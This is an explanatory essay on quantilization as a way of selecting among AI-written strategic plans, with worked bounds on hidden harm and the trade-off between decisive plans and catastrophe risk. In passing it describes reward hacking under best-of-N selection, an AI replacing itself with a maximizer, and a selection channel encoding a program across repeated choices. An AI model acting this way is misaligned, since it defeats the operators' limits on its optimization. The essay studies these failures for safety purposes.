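# Quantilizing over strategic plans: whether softened selection leaves enough power and how safe it is

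## What does it mean to quantilize over strategic plans?

Quantilization is a rule for choosing among options when the score that ranks them is only partly trustworthy. A quantilizer ranks the options by score and picks one at random from the top fraction, rather than taking the highest-scoring one. Jessica Taylor proposed the rule in 2015, when she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the safety of advanced AI. Her paper was published as part of the AI, Ethics, and Society workshop at the 2016 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

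Taylor had in mind the actions of an AI agent in general, but the options can also be whole strategic plans. These are documents that set out how governments, companies or laboratories could solve a large problem, for instance by ending a period of acute danger from AI.

### Decisive plans and bounded tasks

A decisive plan is one that would settle a large strategic problem if people carried it out. Writers on AI alignment usually call the deed itself a pivotal act, and an act qualifies only if it secures a good outcome or greatly raises the chance of one. Building a machine that could only prove theorems from a fixed list would not qualify. It might speed up mathematics, and so help research on AI safety, but the world would be in about as much danger as before. Running fifty human researchers as software at ten thousand times normal speed could qualify, because they would have centuries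 to work on the problem while a few weeks passed for everyone else.

The argument for wanting a pivotal act from early advanced AI is that one laboratory's safe and modest AI does not stop other laboratories from building careless ones. Their research would go on producing more powerful systems until one turned out very well or very badly. On this view, the first powerful systems have to change the odds that later ones turn out well. One writer on the LessWrong page *pivotal acts means something specific* would drop the term altogether, because it artificially divides a continuous range of actions and nudges people towards heroic measures, which are mostly not how complex systems become safer. If that is right, it is a mistake to demand a single decisive plan, and there is much less reason to search hard for one.

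Those who do want a decisive act from an AI often want it from a task-limited system, one that finishes a bounded job and stops. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, defines a task as a goal that a system can satisfy as fully as possible within a bounded region, in limited time and with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not a task, because more effort always yields more paperclips. The entry uses the enchanted broomstick from Disney's sorcerer's apprentice to show how the wording of an apparently bounded goal, filling a cauldron, can go wrong. If the broomstick maximizes the probability that the cauldron is full, it floods the workshop, because it can never be certain (its cameras might be faulty) and one more bucket always raises the probability a little. It could stop if it were allowed to settle for any course of action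 with at least a 95 per cent chance of success.

Task-limited AI is attractive partly because it gives users more control. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* contrasts it with a "Sovereign", an AI that pursues long-term strategy on its own, and notes that users can query a task-limited system before and during the job. Advocates also hope that it needs less power. Yudkowsky argues in *Limited AGI* that activities of limited scope may require only limited material and cognitive powers. Advocates are therefore looking for a job small enough for a limited system and large enough to be decisive. Writing a plan is an obvious candidate because the work has an end and people can read the plan before anyone acts on it.

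### From the generator to the decision

Suppose that a model has learned to imitate committees of experts, including diplomats, chip engineers, lawyers and arms-control inspectors. Its operators ask it for plans to make all large AI training runs (the long computations that produce new AI models) verifiable worldwide, so that governments could check who is training what.

The model is the plan generator, which writes many plans but doesn't carry any of them out. One plan might start with a treaty between a few states, and another with a register of advanced chips. Some plans come up often because committees would often write them, and others rarely come up. The base distribution gives the probability that the generator writes each plan.

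A scorer, which can be a panel of people or a second model, then ranks the plans by estimating how well each would achieve verification. These estimates may be wrong, and the rest of the analysis depends on that possibility. Next, a selection rule picks one of the ranked plans. Finally, people read that plan and decide whether to carry it out, send it back or throw it away.

The simplest selection rule is to ignore the scores and take any plan the generator writes. This gives the plan a typical committee would have produced, with the typical faults, and typical committees can't solve the problems the machine is needed for. The opposite rule is to take the plan with the highest score. A quantilizer sits between the two, drawing from the top-scoring fraction q of the base distribution. With q equal to 1 it imitates the committees, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer over the plans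 they could have written. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, describes a quantilizer based on human behaviour as a compromise between a human and a maximizer, with the score steering it towards results and the human-like distribution steering it towards safer and more predictable strategies.

A quantilizer draws at random from the whole top group, so no plan becomes vastly more likely than it was among the committees' plans. This allowed Taylor to prove a bound on the expected harm. Always taking the plan at the 99th percentile would again make the outcome depend on a single plan. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) argues more generally that a strategy that gives some action much more probability than the base distribution does can fail arbitrarily badly if that action has a hidden flaw. The paper adds that a system that maximizes a blend of score and human-likeness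 also tends to settle on one fixed action.

Quantilizing also differs from accepting any plan whose score clears a threshold, although MIRI presents it as a way of making that older idea, known as satisficing, precise. A threshold alone does not exclude extreme solutions, because they clear it too. Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives the example of an AI whose job is to paint one car pink. A rule that accepts any policy at least 95 per cent likely to succeed also accepts one that is 99.999999 per cent likely to succeed, however extreme its methods. It may even accept a policy in which the AI replaces itself with a maximizer.

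The counterpart in the verification case is a plan whose first step hands the whole problem to a stronger, maximizing AI. Such a plan could clear almost any threshold. A quantilizer could also draw it, but how often is limited by how common it is among the committees' plans. MIRI answers this worry by saying that a quantilizer which treats delegation as bizarre will avoid it. That depends on the committees, because experts who like the idea of giving the job to a powerful AI would propose such plans themselves, making delegation a normal part of the base distribution.

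### Why the best-scoring plan is suspect

Choosing the highest-scoring plan can cause harm when the score leaves out something important. Taylor's abstract, which MIRI reprints, describes an AI meant to make money on the stock market that doesn't consider whether it might accidentally cause a crash. Because its measure of success counts only money, it ranks a strategy that makes slightly more money and crashes the market above one that makes slightly less and doesn't. MIRI adds the example of a system that reduces cancer rates by increasing the rate of another terminal illness.

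The same failure is easy to construct for the verification plans. If the score counts only the share of large training runs that inspectors can verify, a plan that sabotages the power supply of the world's data centres does very well, because few runs are left to verify. Hardly any committee would write such a plan, but a search through every possible plan would find it, and it would score at or near the top.

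A less dramatic problem is probably more common, in which the scorer counts the right things but misjudges them, for example by giving too much credit for confident prose or a timetable with no gaps. Each score then reflects both the plan's quality and the scorer's error, and either can put a plan at the top. Weak selection mostly removes bad plans, but among the few highest-scoring plans out of a very large number, differences in score may come more from the scorer's errors than from the plans' merits.

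The Goodhart effect is the tendency of strong selection on an imperfect score to pick options whose score is wrong. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. Taylor (2016), in *Another view of quantilizers*, illustrates the effect with a paperclip factory. Output and usefulness to the owner usually rise together, but a factory that makes extremely many paperclips is likely to be quite bad by the owner's values. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish several mechanisms by which optimizing a useful metric reaches a point where further optimization is ineffective or harmful.

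*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates the pattern with a small worked example. It has a short list of possible outputs, each with a true reward, and a proxy score that wrongly favours two low-quality outputs that are rare at the start. Before any optimization, the average true reward is 0.3085. As pressure on the proxy grows, the average rises to about 0.666 and then falls to 0.398. Strong pressure therefore loses three quarters of the gain from moderate pressure, though the result is still better than with no selection. Someone using a quantilizer hopes to stop near the peak.

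The same example has a second proxy, whose largest error is on an output that was already common. With this proxy, the true reward falls from the outset. Even a method that could move only a bounded distance from the starting point ended with a true reward of about 0.042 and a proxy score of 0.870. These numbers were chosen for illustration, so they do not show how often real scorers fail in this way, but the possibility is a problem for quantilized planning. If committees often write a certain kind of plan that sounds impressive but fails, and the scorer also rates such plans highly, a draw from the top fraction will favour them.

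### Running the rule on a language model

A quantilizer over plans written as text is easy to approximate. The operator samples many plans from a language model, has the scorer rate each one, and picks one from the top fraction q, with equal probability for each. With a thousand plans and q set at one in a hundred, the operator picks from the top ten. LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a practical, buildable design, which seems fair for an exact quantilizer over everything an agent might do.

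The approximate quantilizer is very close to best-of-N, a method developers already use, which draws N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes best-of-N as perhaps the simplest strategy for selecting among a model's responses. In that setting, the scores come from a reward model, which is trained to predict how good a response is. The two methods can use the same samples and scores, and differ only in the last step, where best-of-N takes the top plan of the thousand and the quantilizer draws at random from the top ten. Best-of-N selects only mildly when N is small, because it has few options to choose from, but with a large N it becomes open to reward hacking, which means raising the score at the expense of real quality. *From Curiosity to Caution* addresses this by lowering the scores of responses about which the reward model is uncertain,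 while keeping the selection rule the same. An operator could combine this penalty with quantilizing.

With this approximation, an operator who wants plans from the top millionth must generate and score about a million, on average, for each one that qualifies. The samples must also come from the distribution that the operator trusts. A model that has been trained further to get higher ratings may no longer write what the committees would have written.

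Whether the proposal is worth pursuing depends first on whether the plan it chooses is strong enough to do the job. Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, treats randomizing the choice as equivalent to reducing optimization power, and he accepts that this inherently makes the system less useful. A more specific worry, raised on Arbital, is that a quantilizer would tend to fall short of good long-run outcomes if they are very improbable from the world's current state. Decisive plans could well be rare among the plans committees write, since otherwise someone might have adopted one by now. In that case, the top group may consist largely of plans that are competent but not decisive.

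The second question is whether that plan is safer than the best-scoring one. The stock-market story suggests it should be, but MIRI reports Taylor's own finding that quantilizers behave poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. A plan to change how the whole world trains AI could easily be such an action. Carey, who counts quantilization among the best innovations in AI safety, wrote in 2019 that it was still unclear whether it could handle any realistic task that might be pivotal.

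## What does the quantilizer guarantee, and on what conditions?

Taylor's guarantee covers harm that the scorer doesn't measure. It limits how far selection can multiply the average harm of plans drawn from the base distribution, even if the scorer ranks the most dangerous plans at the top. The operator needs to know how much harm the committees' plans would do on average, but not which plans are dangerous.

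### The definition and the cost bound

Let D(a) be the probability that the generator writes plan a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. To find Q, we rank all the plans from highest to lowest score and go down the list until their total probability under D reaches q. Q(a) is D(a)/q for each plan above that cutoff and zero for each plan below it. If a plan straddles the cutoff, it gets the remaining probability.

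Suppose q is 0.01 and the three highest-scoring plans have, in order, base probabilities of 0.004, 0.003 and 0.005. The quantilizer picks the first two with probabilities 0.4 and 0.3. The third would get 0.5, but only 0.3 is left, so it gets 0.3 and every other plan gets zero.

The bound follows in three steps.

1. Every plan satisfies Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Above the cutoff the two sides are equal, at the cutoff the plan gets at most D(a)/q, and below it Q(a) is zero.
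2. Let h(a) be the harm that plan a would do, where h(a) is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) gives Q(a)h(a) ≤ D(a)h(a)/q.
3. Add this up over all plans. The left side becomes the expected harm of the quantilizer's choice, and the right side becomes the expected harm of an unselected plan, divided by q.

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore does at most 10 times the expected harm of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times (MIRI gives the same figures). The argument works for every non-negative h, so nobody has to write h down. If h were negative, multiplying by it would reverse the inequality in the second step. The non-negativity condition becomes important when plans can also have unseen benefits.

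For catastrophes, set h(a) to 1 if plan a would cause one and to 0 otherwise. The base distribution's expected harm is then the catastrophic share, c, the probability that a plan drawn from it at random would cause a catastrophe if carried out. The quantilizer's risk of catastrophe is at most c/q. If one committee plan in 100,000 is catastrophic, the limits are as follows.

| q | Largest factor by which a plan's probability can grow | Highest possible risk of catastrophe |
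|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1 in 10 |

At q = 0.00001 the limit reaches 1 and so offers no protection. The table's figures also depend on knowing c, which is hard to estimate for plans that nobody has carried out.

These are worst cases, because the risk reaches c/q only if every catastrophic plan falls within the top fraction. If scores had nothing to do with catastrophe, the risk would stay at c for any q, and if catastrophic plans reliably scored near the bottom, the risk would fall to zero. For verification, there is some reason to take the worst case seriously, because a plan to sabotage the world's data centres would score well for the same reason that it is dangerous.

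The bound also covers only a single choice of a whole plan. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where an agent chooses repeatedly. If the operators build a verification plan in three stages (a treaty, an inspection scheme and a set of penalties) and quantilize each stage separately at q = 0.1, any option at a given stage becomes at most 10 times as likely, but a particular combination of the three can become 1,000 times as likely. This matters when the harm comes from the combination, such as penalties that are harmless under most treaties but would start a war under one of them. Drawing a complete plan once at q = 0.1 keeps the factor to at most 10.

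Human review can have a similar effect. If reviewers reject nine plans in ten and ask for another draw each time, a plan they like can become up to 10 times more likely than under the quantilizer alone. Competent reviewers will reject the catastrophic plans, so the risk should fall. But if the confident prose that misled the scorer also misleads the reviewers, the worst case rises from c/q to 10c/q.

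### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Taylor's optimality theorem shows that no other rule can offer the same cost bound and choose better plans when the operator knows nothing about the hidden harm except its average over the base distribution. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves this by imagining an adversary.

Let k be the average hidden harm of the committees' plans. The adversary knows the operator's selection rule and may place the harm on any plans, provided that this average stays at k. The adversary does the most damage by putting all the harm on the plan with the highest selection ratio, meaning the one whose probability the operator's rule increases by the largest factor. If the committees write that plan with probability D(a), the adversary can give it harm k/D(a) and keep the average at k. The operator picks the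 plan with probability D(a) times the selection ratio, so the operator's expected harm is k times that ratio.

Suppose an operator always chooses the highest-scoring plan, which a committee would write once in a million times. If k is 1, the adversary can give that plan a harm of one million, and the operator suffers all of it. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes an expected harm of at most 100, however the adversary assigns harm to plans.

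The worst case therefore depends only on the largest selection ratio. Suppose the operator wants the highest expected score without letting any plan become more than 1/q times likelier. The quantilizer achieves this by giving the top plan as much probability as the limit allows, then the second plan, and so on down the ranking until no probability is left. No other rule with the same worst-case harm has a higher expected score.

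The theorem leaves the choice of q open, but if score and harm are measured in the same units, an operator can choose the q with the highest guaranteed result, which is the expected score minus k/q. As an invented example, suppose that the committees' plans score 30 on average, the top tenth 50, the top hundredth 60 and the top thousandth 65, and that k is 0.1. The guaranteed results are then 29.9 for plain imitation, 49 for the top tenth, 50 for the top hundredth and −35 for the top thousandth, so the operator should keep about one plan in a hundred. If k were 1, the top tenth would be best, with a guarantee of 40. If k were 10, plain imitation would be best. The best q thus depends heavily on how harmful the committees' ordinary plans are.

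An operator who knows something besides k can sometimes do better than a quantilizer. For example, one with good reason to think that the very highest scores are mostly mistakes might discard the top thousandth of plans as well as the bottom 99 per cent. Under the theorem's assumptions, this would only lower the expected score, because the harm could be anywhere. But with real scorers the suspicion is often reasonable, so the theorem is best understood as a result about what to do when the operator knows almost nothing besides k.

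The guarantee also doesn't cover any plan that the committees would never write. Carey proves that if a rule gives any probability to a plan whose base probability is zero, the expected harm has no limit, because the adversary can make that plan as harmful as they like without changing the committees' average. An operator could easily lose the guarantee by accident, for example by having a second model "improve" the plan after the draw. If the result is something no committee would have written, the bound covers only the original plan.

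### Why a weighted sum lacks this protection

Suppose an operator adds to each plan's score a bonus for how likely the committees were to write it, then takes the plan with the highest total. Whatever the weight on the bonus, this selects a single plan with probability 1, so that plan's selection ratio is 1/D(a), which is enormous for long texts. If a plan has 500 words and the generator gave each word a probability of 1/2, its base probability is one in 2^500, or about one in 10^150. Carey considers the limiting case, a continuous range of options that each have a base probability of zero, and concludes that the possible loss is unbounded. He adds that all the published methods he knew of for combining imitation with reward-seeking were variations on a weighted sum.

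Judging plans by these numbers somewhat exaggerates the problem, because harm rarely depends on a plan's exact wording. If a flaw lies in an idea, such as giving inspectors the power to disable chips remotely, then every plan built on that idea shares it, and the relevant ratio is the one for the whole family of plans. With a large bonus for likelihood, the chosen plan would tend to come from a common family, whose ratio might be only 10 or 20. However, the operator has no guarantee of this, because a flaw can also be in one unusual clause of an otherwise typical plan.

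Language models are usually trained to maximize a reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model. The penalty applies to the whole distribution of outputs, and it keeps the model from settling on a single one. It is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the selection ratio over the outputs that the new model produces. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the known solution, which multiplies each output's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If rewards run from 0 to 10 and the penalty has a weight of 1, the factor for a top-scoring plan can be as high as e^10, or about 22,000. This limit depends on the range of the scores, so a scorer that occasionally gave a plan 50 instead of 10 would in effect remove it.

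The average can also be small when the ratio for one plan is huge. Suppose a system follows the committees 99 per cent of the time and in the remaining 1 per cent chooses one particular plan that they would write once in 10^20 times. Its KL divergence is only about 0.6 bits, compared with 6.6 bits for a quantilizer with q = 0.01. But that plan is now 10^18 times more likely, and if all the hidden harm is in it, the expected harm grows by the same factor.

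### When the unseen effects can be good as well as bad

So far the score has missed only harm, but Carey extended the analysis to cases where it can also miss benefits. In his framework, a plan's true value is its score plus a hidden value, which may be positive or negative. The operator knows that the committees' plans are adequate, meaning that their hidden value averages at least −k. Carey reasons that a teacher may leave something important out of the instructions but must then show it in the demonstrations. The strength of the quantilizer's guarantee depends on how far the hidden value can go in each direction.

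Quantilizing gives the best guarantee when hidden value has an upper limit but no lower limit. In Taylor's original setting the upper limit is zero, meaning plans are never better than their scores, and the loss of hidden value is guaranteed to be at most k/q. If plans can be better than their scores by as much as b, this bound rises by (1/q − 1) × b, which is 99 times b when q = 0.01.

The correction is this large because unseen benefits can hide unseen harm in the committees' record. Suppose that 99 of every 100 committee plans turn out one point better than their scores, and the remaining plan turns out 99 points worse. The scores are right on average, so k is zero and the committees look safe. But if the bad plan has the highest score, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will choose it every time and get a result 99 points below its score.

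The result changes when losses have a limit but unseen benefits don't. A government choosing between designs for a small research prize might be in this position, since the worst outcome is a wasted budget. Taking the highest-scoring option then guarantees its score minus the largest possible loss, while imitating the committees guarantees their average score minus k. Carey shows that no mixture can guarantee more than the better of these two, so quantilizing can't improve the guarantee. A cautious operator would calculate both guarantees and maximize or imitate, depending on which is higher.

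If hidden value has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has a guarantee. Any selection makes at least one plan more likely and another less likely. Suppose the committees write two plans equally often, and the selection rule doubles the probability of one and drops the other. The adversary can give the favoured plan a huge hidden harm and the dropped plan an equally large hidden benefit. The average value of the committees' plans doesn't change, but the operator gets the harm without the benefit. The adversary can do this however gentle the selection is, although it needs larger hidden effects to do the same damage when selection is gentler.

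Strategic plans seem to fit this last case best. A worldwide scheme for verifying AI training might prevent a war that nobody foresaw, or it might give a future dictator the tools to control all computing. The scorer would probably miss both effects. Carey's theorems therefore don't guarantee in general that a quantilizer over such plans will do better than the committees, or even nearly as well, once we count the unseen consequences.

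Carey also lists four conditions that a real task must meet to resemble Taylor's setting. Doing better than a human demonstrator by a modest factor must be enough for the task. Everything important must be either in the score or in the demonstrations. Selection must not change how often very large unseen benefits occur. Finally, the score must rise steeply enough among the better options to justify departing from imitation.

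The condition about unseen benefits is probably the hardest to meet for the verification plans. By convention, diplomats who write arms-control plans often include regular meetings between military officers, which might reduce the risk of an accidental war. If plans are scored only on the share of training runs under inspection, these meetings add nothing to the score, and shorter plans that leave them out might score higher. A selected plan without the meetings could leave the world worse off than a typical committee's plan, even if it contained no harmful step.

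The catastrophe bound still holds despite this difficulty, because it counts harm without subtracting benefits. If c is the share of committee plans that would cause a catastrophe, the quantilizer's risk is at most c/q, whatever else those plans might achieve. But evidence about c is usually evidence about net results. Even if experts' plans have mostly worked out well, that doesn't show that few of them were dangerous, since some may have done great damage and others may have prevented it. When ordinary plans have very large effects, both good and bad, the true c may be far above 1 in 100,000, in which case c/q is too high to offer much protection.

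A rule can work well even where the theorems give no guarantee. In Carey's experiments with simulated tasks, quantilizing helped most on a task where it had no guarantee. But a guarantee matters more than usual for decisive plans, because nobody can try such a plan a thousand times to see how often it fails.

### An optimizer with a few bits of choice

In terms of power, a quantilizer is comparable to an optimizer with about log2(1/q) bits of choice, which is 6.6 bits for q = 0.01 and 13.3 bits for q = 0.0001. For example, suppose a perfect optimizer can communicate only by naming a number on a list of 1,024 plans drawn at random from the committees' distribution, which takes ten bits. The best plan on the list has roughly a 63 per cent chance of being in the top 1,024th of that distribution, so this optimizer does about as well as a quantilizer with q near one in a thousand.

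Critics object that if a quantilizer is only an optimizer with a narrow output channel, it should have the same weaknesses as any attempt to keep a powerful system safe by restricting what it can output. AI safety researchers had considered that approach long before quantilizers were proposed, and MIRI's researchers in particular were not satisfied with it.

The objection is strongest when the base distribution consists of random strings or random computer programs. A particular n-bit program comes up about once in 2^n draws, whether it is useful or dangerous. Since nearly all random programs do nothing of value, the operator needs a very small q to get any useful result, and a q that small also lets the quantilizer find any dangerous program of similar length. Instructions to build an unrestricted maximizer might be quite short.

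The objection is much weaker when the base distribution is committees' plans, because the quantilizer then uses its ten bits only to choose among texts that a committee might have written. This is like a human imitator whose random seed is chosen by a powerful optimizer, where the optimizer cannot select a plan that is extremely rare among committees. How safe this is depends almost entirely on the committees. A quantilizer over random programs and one over expert plans may carry very different risks even if they have the same number of bits of choice.

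The equivalence is also loose, because it holds only up to a constant number of extra bits. That constant matters little when comparing the lengths of long programs, but each extra bit doubles the worst-case harm in Taylor's bound. If the constant were 20 bits, two systems that count as equivalent could have bounds that differ by a factor of about a million. The comparison is therefore useful for judging how little power a quantilizer has, but a poor guide to how much harm it can do.

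The comparison does point to a weakness in repeated use. Ten bits are too few to spell out a dangerous program, but a thousand choices of ten bits each add up to ten thousand bits. In an extreme case, a trading system chooses every minute whether to buy or sell a share, and each choice is at most twice as likely as it would be with a coin toss. Over a million minutes, its trading record could still encode a complete program, and if another computer ran that record as code, the limit on each choice would have given no protection. Operators who draw one verification plan don't have this problem, but those who use the same system every day to steer a long negotiation might.

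### Best-of-N and the same limit

Best-of-N also has a bound: its expected harm is at most N times that of the base distribution. A plan can win only if it appears among the N draws, and the chance of that is at most N × D(a), so no plan becomes more than N times as likely. Beirami and colleagues give the exact probability of each output when no two scores are equal, which is the chance that all N draws score no higher than that output minus the chance that they all score strictly lower. For a very rare plan with the highest score, this is almost exactly N × D(a), so the selection ratio can approach N.

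In the worst case, taking the best of 100 plans is no more dangerous than quantilizing at q = 0.01. It is slightly less effective, as we would expect from the optimality theorem. A quantilizer takes all its plans from the top hundredth, whereas the best of 100 random plans comes from the top hundredth only about 63 per cent of the time. Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-N beats a fresh draw from the original model at most N/(N + 1) of the time, or 99.0 per cent for N = 100. For a quantilizer over many plans, the figure would be 99.5 per cent.

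The difference is larger when an operator applies both rules to the same thousand plans. Taking the top plan allows a selection ratio of up to 1,000. Picking at random from the top ten limits the ratio to 100, because a plan must appear among the thousand and then be chosen in a one-in-ten draw. With c at 1 in 100,000, the worst-case risk is 1 in 100 for the first rule and 1 in 1,000 for the second. Best-of-100 would give the same limit as the second rule with a tenth as many plans.

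These limits can overstate the selection when the generator repeats itself. Beirami and colleagues showed that log N − (N − 1)/N (with natural logarithms), which many researchers had used as the formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Increasing N can only raise the better output's probability from one half to nearly 1, so the divergence never exceeds one bit, while the formula grows without limit. Similarly, if the committees had only a dozen basic ideas between them, and plans were scored only on those ideas, drawing a million plans would select among the ideas no more strongly than drawing a few hundred.

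Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, describes the choice of N as a trade-off between capability and safety. When the scorer is perfect, the trade-off disappears, and *From Curiosity to Caution* notes that taking the top response is then the best strategy. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when the scorer is wrong mainly at the top of its range, true quality under best-of-N eventually falls as N grows.

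With a language model, some of the selection may happen before anyone scores a plan. In a short note on models such as GPT-3, Carey observed that a generator of human-like text can count as a quantilizer, but one with a very low q, equal to the likelihood that a human would have written the prompt. If operators trust human writing in general, and only one text in a billion begins like their prompt, the prompt alone can make a harmful continuation up to a billion times more likely. Quantilizing the answers at q = 0.01 would raise that limit to 100 billion. The prompt doesn't raise the limit if operators instead trust the work of expert committees given the same assignment, and the model imitates those committees accurately. If the imitation is inaccurate, its errors multiply the limit too. At q = 0.01, a plan that the model writes ten times as often as real committees would can become 1,000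 times more likely than it was among the committees.

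## How much selection does a decisive plan need?

A quantilizer that selects weakly enough to be safe might hardly ever return a decisive plan. How often it does depends on the decisive share, d, the probability that a plan drawn from the base distribution would be decisive. A plan that settled the verification problem and also started a war would count as both decisive and catastrophic.

### Success and risk grow together

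Suppose the scorer ranks every decisive plan above all the others but can't tell which plans are catastrophic. The chance of drawing a decisive plan is then d/q if q is larger than d, because the top fraction includes all the decisive plans, and 1 otherwise, because it includes only decisive plans. By the cost bound, the risk of catastrophe is at most c/q. The table shows both figures when one committee plan in a thousand is decisive.

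| q | Chance of a decisive plan (d = 1/1,000) | Highest possible risk if c = 1/100,000 | Highest possible risk if c = 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 10% | 100% |

As long as q is above d, the chance of success and the risk bound are both proportional to 1/q, so their ratio stays at d/c. With c at 1 in 100,000, the chance of success is 100 times the risk bound, whether q is 0.1 or 0.001. Softening the selection by raising q therefore lowers both in the same proportion. With c at 1 in 1,000, the bound reaches 100 per cent when success becomes certain, so it no longer limits the risk.

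At q = d the rule returns a random decisive plan, drawn in proportion to how often it appears among the committees' plans. The true risk is then the share of decisive plans that are catastrophic. This share equals c/d only if every catastrophic plan is also decisive, and it is much lower if the committees' catastrophic plans are mostly botched treaties that settle nothing. Making q smaller than d can't improve the chance of success. It only narrows the choice to the decisive plans with the highest scores, and the differences in score among decisive plans may be errors.

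Other selection rules face the same trade-off. Suppose committees write decisive plans with probability d and catastrophic plans with probability c, and a rule returns a decisive plan with probability s. The rule has made decisive plans s/d times as likely on average. If the catastrophic plans are among the decisive plans the rule favours most, the risk is at least s × c/d, provided c ≤ d. The quantilizer's worst-case risk is the same for the same chance of success, so operators who know only the scores can't guarantee a lower risk without accepting a smaller chance of a decisive plan.

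The exchange also removes the usual reason for choosing an intermediate q. Let V be the value of a decisive plan and L the loss from a catastrophe, and suppose that nothing else matters. For any q above d, the guaranteed result is (dV − cL)/q. If dV is larger than cL, lowering q improves this result until q reaches d. If dV is smaller, the guarantee is negative and selection makes it worse, so the operators should leave the plans alone. An intermediate q is therefore never best. It was best in the earlier example with gradually rising scores because a moderately better plan was worth having there, whereas here only a decisive plan has any value.

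Operators might instead start from the largest risk they will accept, r. Then q must be at least c/r, which limits the guaranteed chance of a decisive plan to the smaller of r × d/c and 1. If they accept a 1 per cent risk and decisive plans are a hundred times as common as catastrophic ones, they can be certain of getting a decisive plan. If the two kinds are equally common, the chance is 1 per cent. If one plan in a million is decisive and one in 100,000 is catastrophic, it is 0.1 per cent.

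MIRI mentions a possible way to improve these terms, which Taylor called targeted-impact quantilization. The operators require the quantilizer to have low impact only in a domain they specify, and may then get more of the benefit of maximizing without a proportional increase in risk. For the verification plans, that domain might be relations between nuclear powers. But the operators would need to know in advance where a catastrophe could start. A scheme to inspect the world's computing affects trade, espionage and domestic politics as well as military relations, so they could easily protect the wrong domain.

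### Drawing again

At q = 0.01, nine draws in ten return a plan that isn't decisive. If the operators can tell this by reading the plan, they will probably put it aside and draw again. They need ten draws on average to find a decisive plan, and the one they find is a random decisive plan, as if they had set q equal to d. The risk is again up to c/d, which is 1 per cent in the first case of the table, rather than the 0.1 per cent for one draw.

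Suppose instead that the operators can find out whether a plan is decisive only by carrying it out. They then make q/d attempts on average before one succeeds, and each attempt has a risk of at most c/q. The expected number of catastrophes is therefore at most (q/d) × (c/q) = c/d, which doesn't depend on q. For example, they would make an average of a hundred attempts at a risk of up to 0.01 per cent each with q at 0.1, or ten attempts at up to 0.1 per cent each with q at 0.01, and the bound is 0.01 expected catastrophes in both cases.

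The lower figure for a single soft draw therefore applies only to operators who are willing to stop without a decisive plan. Stopping may be hard for them, because they turned to the generator when ordinary committees hadn't solved the problem, and after nine useless plans it is still unsolved and they have less time to solve it.

Softer selection still has one advantage, which the formula leaves out. Operators who make a hundred small attempts can learn from each one, and might stop if the early failures look dangerous. This advantage is larger when plans are easier to reverse. Operators can reconsider after a pilot inspection at one data centre, but a treaty that makes every country hand over its chip records would be difficult to undo.

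### What scoring mistakes change

Real scorers will rank some decisive plans too low and some useless plans too high. Let t be the share of decisive plans that reach the top fraction q. The chance of success falls from d/q to t × d/q, but the risk bound stays at c/q because it already allows for the worst possible ranking. If only 30 per cent of the decisive plans reach the top fraction at q = 0.001, the operators have a 30 per cent chance of success and still face a risk of up to 1 per cent.

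More selection won't always make up for this. Suppose there are a million committee plans, of which 1,000 are decisive. The scorer gives full marks to 800 of these and to 5,000 plans that sound just as good but would fail. All 5,800 get the same score, so a plan drawn from them is decisive about 14 per cent of the time. That is the chance of success at q = 0.0058, where the top fraction is exactly this group, and at any smaller q. With c at 1 in 100,000, the risk bound rises from 0.17 per cent at q = 0.0058 to 1 per cent at q = 0.001 and 10 per cent at q = 0.0001. Reducing q below 0.0058 therefore raises the risk bound without improving the chance of success. If the scorer also scores the most polished failures highest, the chance of success falls.

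To get beyond 14 per cent, the operators need somebody who can recognize a decisive plan on reading it, which the scorer couldn't do. That person would have to read about seven plans, on average, to find one. The risk would then be at most 1.25 per cent, slightly above c/d, because the search excludes the 200 decisive plans that the scorer missed.

Whether such a person exists is disputed. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, says that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, seems to argue that people couldn't verify a pivotal act proposed by an AI. Christiano thinks this is probably wrong. In his view, research and development in virtually every field shows that checking a result is much easier than producing it.

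That is convincing for parts of a verification plan. Engineers can test whether a sensor detects a training run, even if they could never have designed it. It is less convincing for the plan as a whole, because testing a treaty means watching how other countries behave over many years. Even in chess, where the winner is clear, strong programs often play excellent moves that people judge to be bad.

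### How common are decisive plans?

The one-in-a-thousand figure was an assumption, and nobody has measured d. Writers on AI risk disagree enormously about d, although they usually frame the question as whether a safe and fairly weak AI could be enough.

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that no "pivotal weak" use of AI exists, meaning one that is strong enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI but safe because the AI itself is weak. His usual example of a strong enough act is burning all GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. He doesn't recommend this, and he considers it a mild overestimate of the power required. He reasons that people can't solve the problem today against opponents of about equal ability who don't want it solved, so they would need a system that can do things they were not close to working out themselves.

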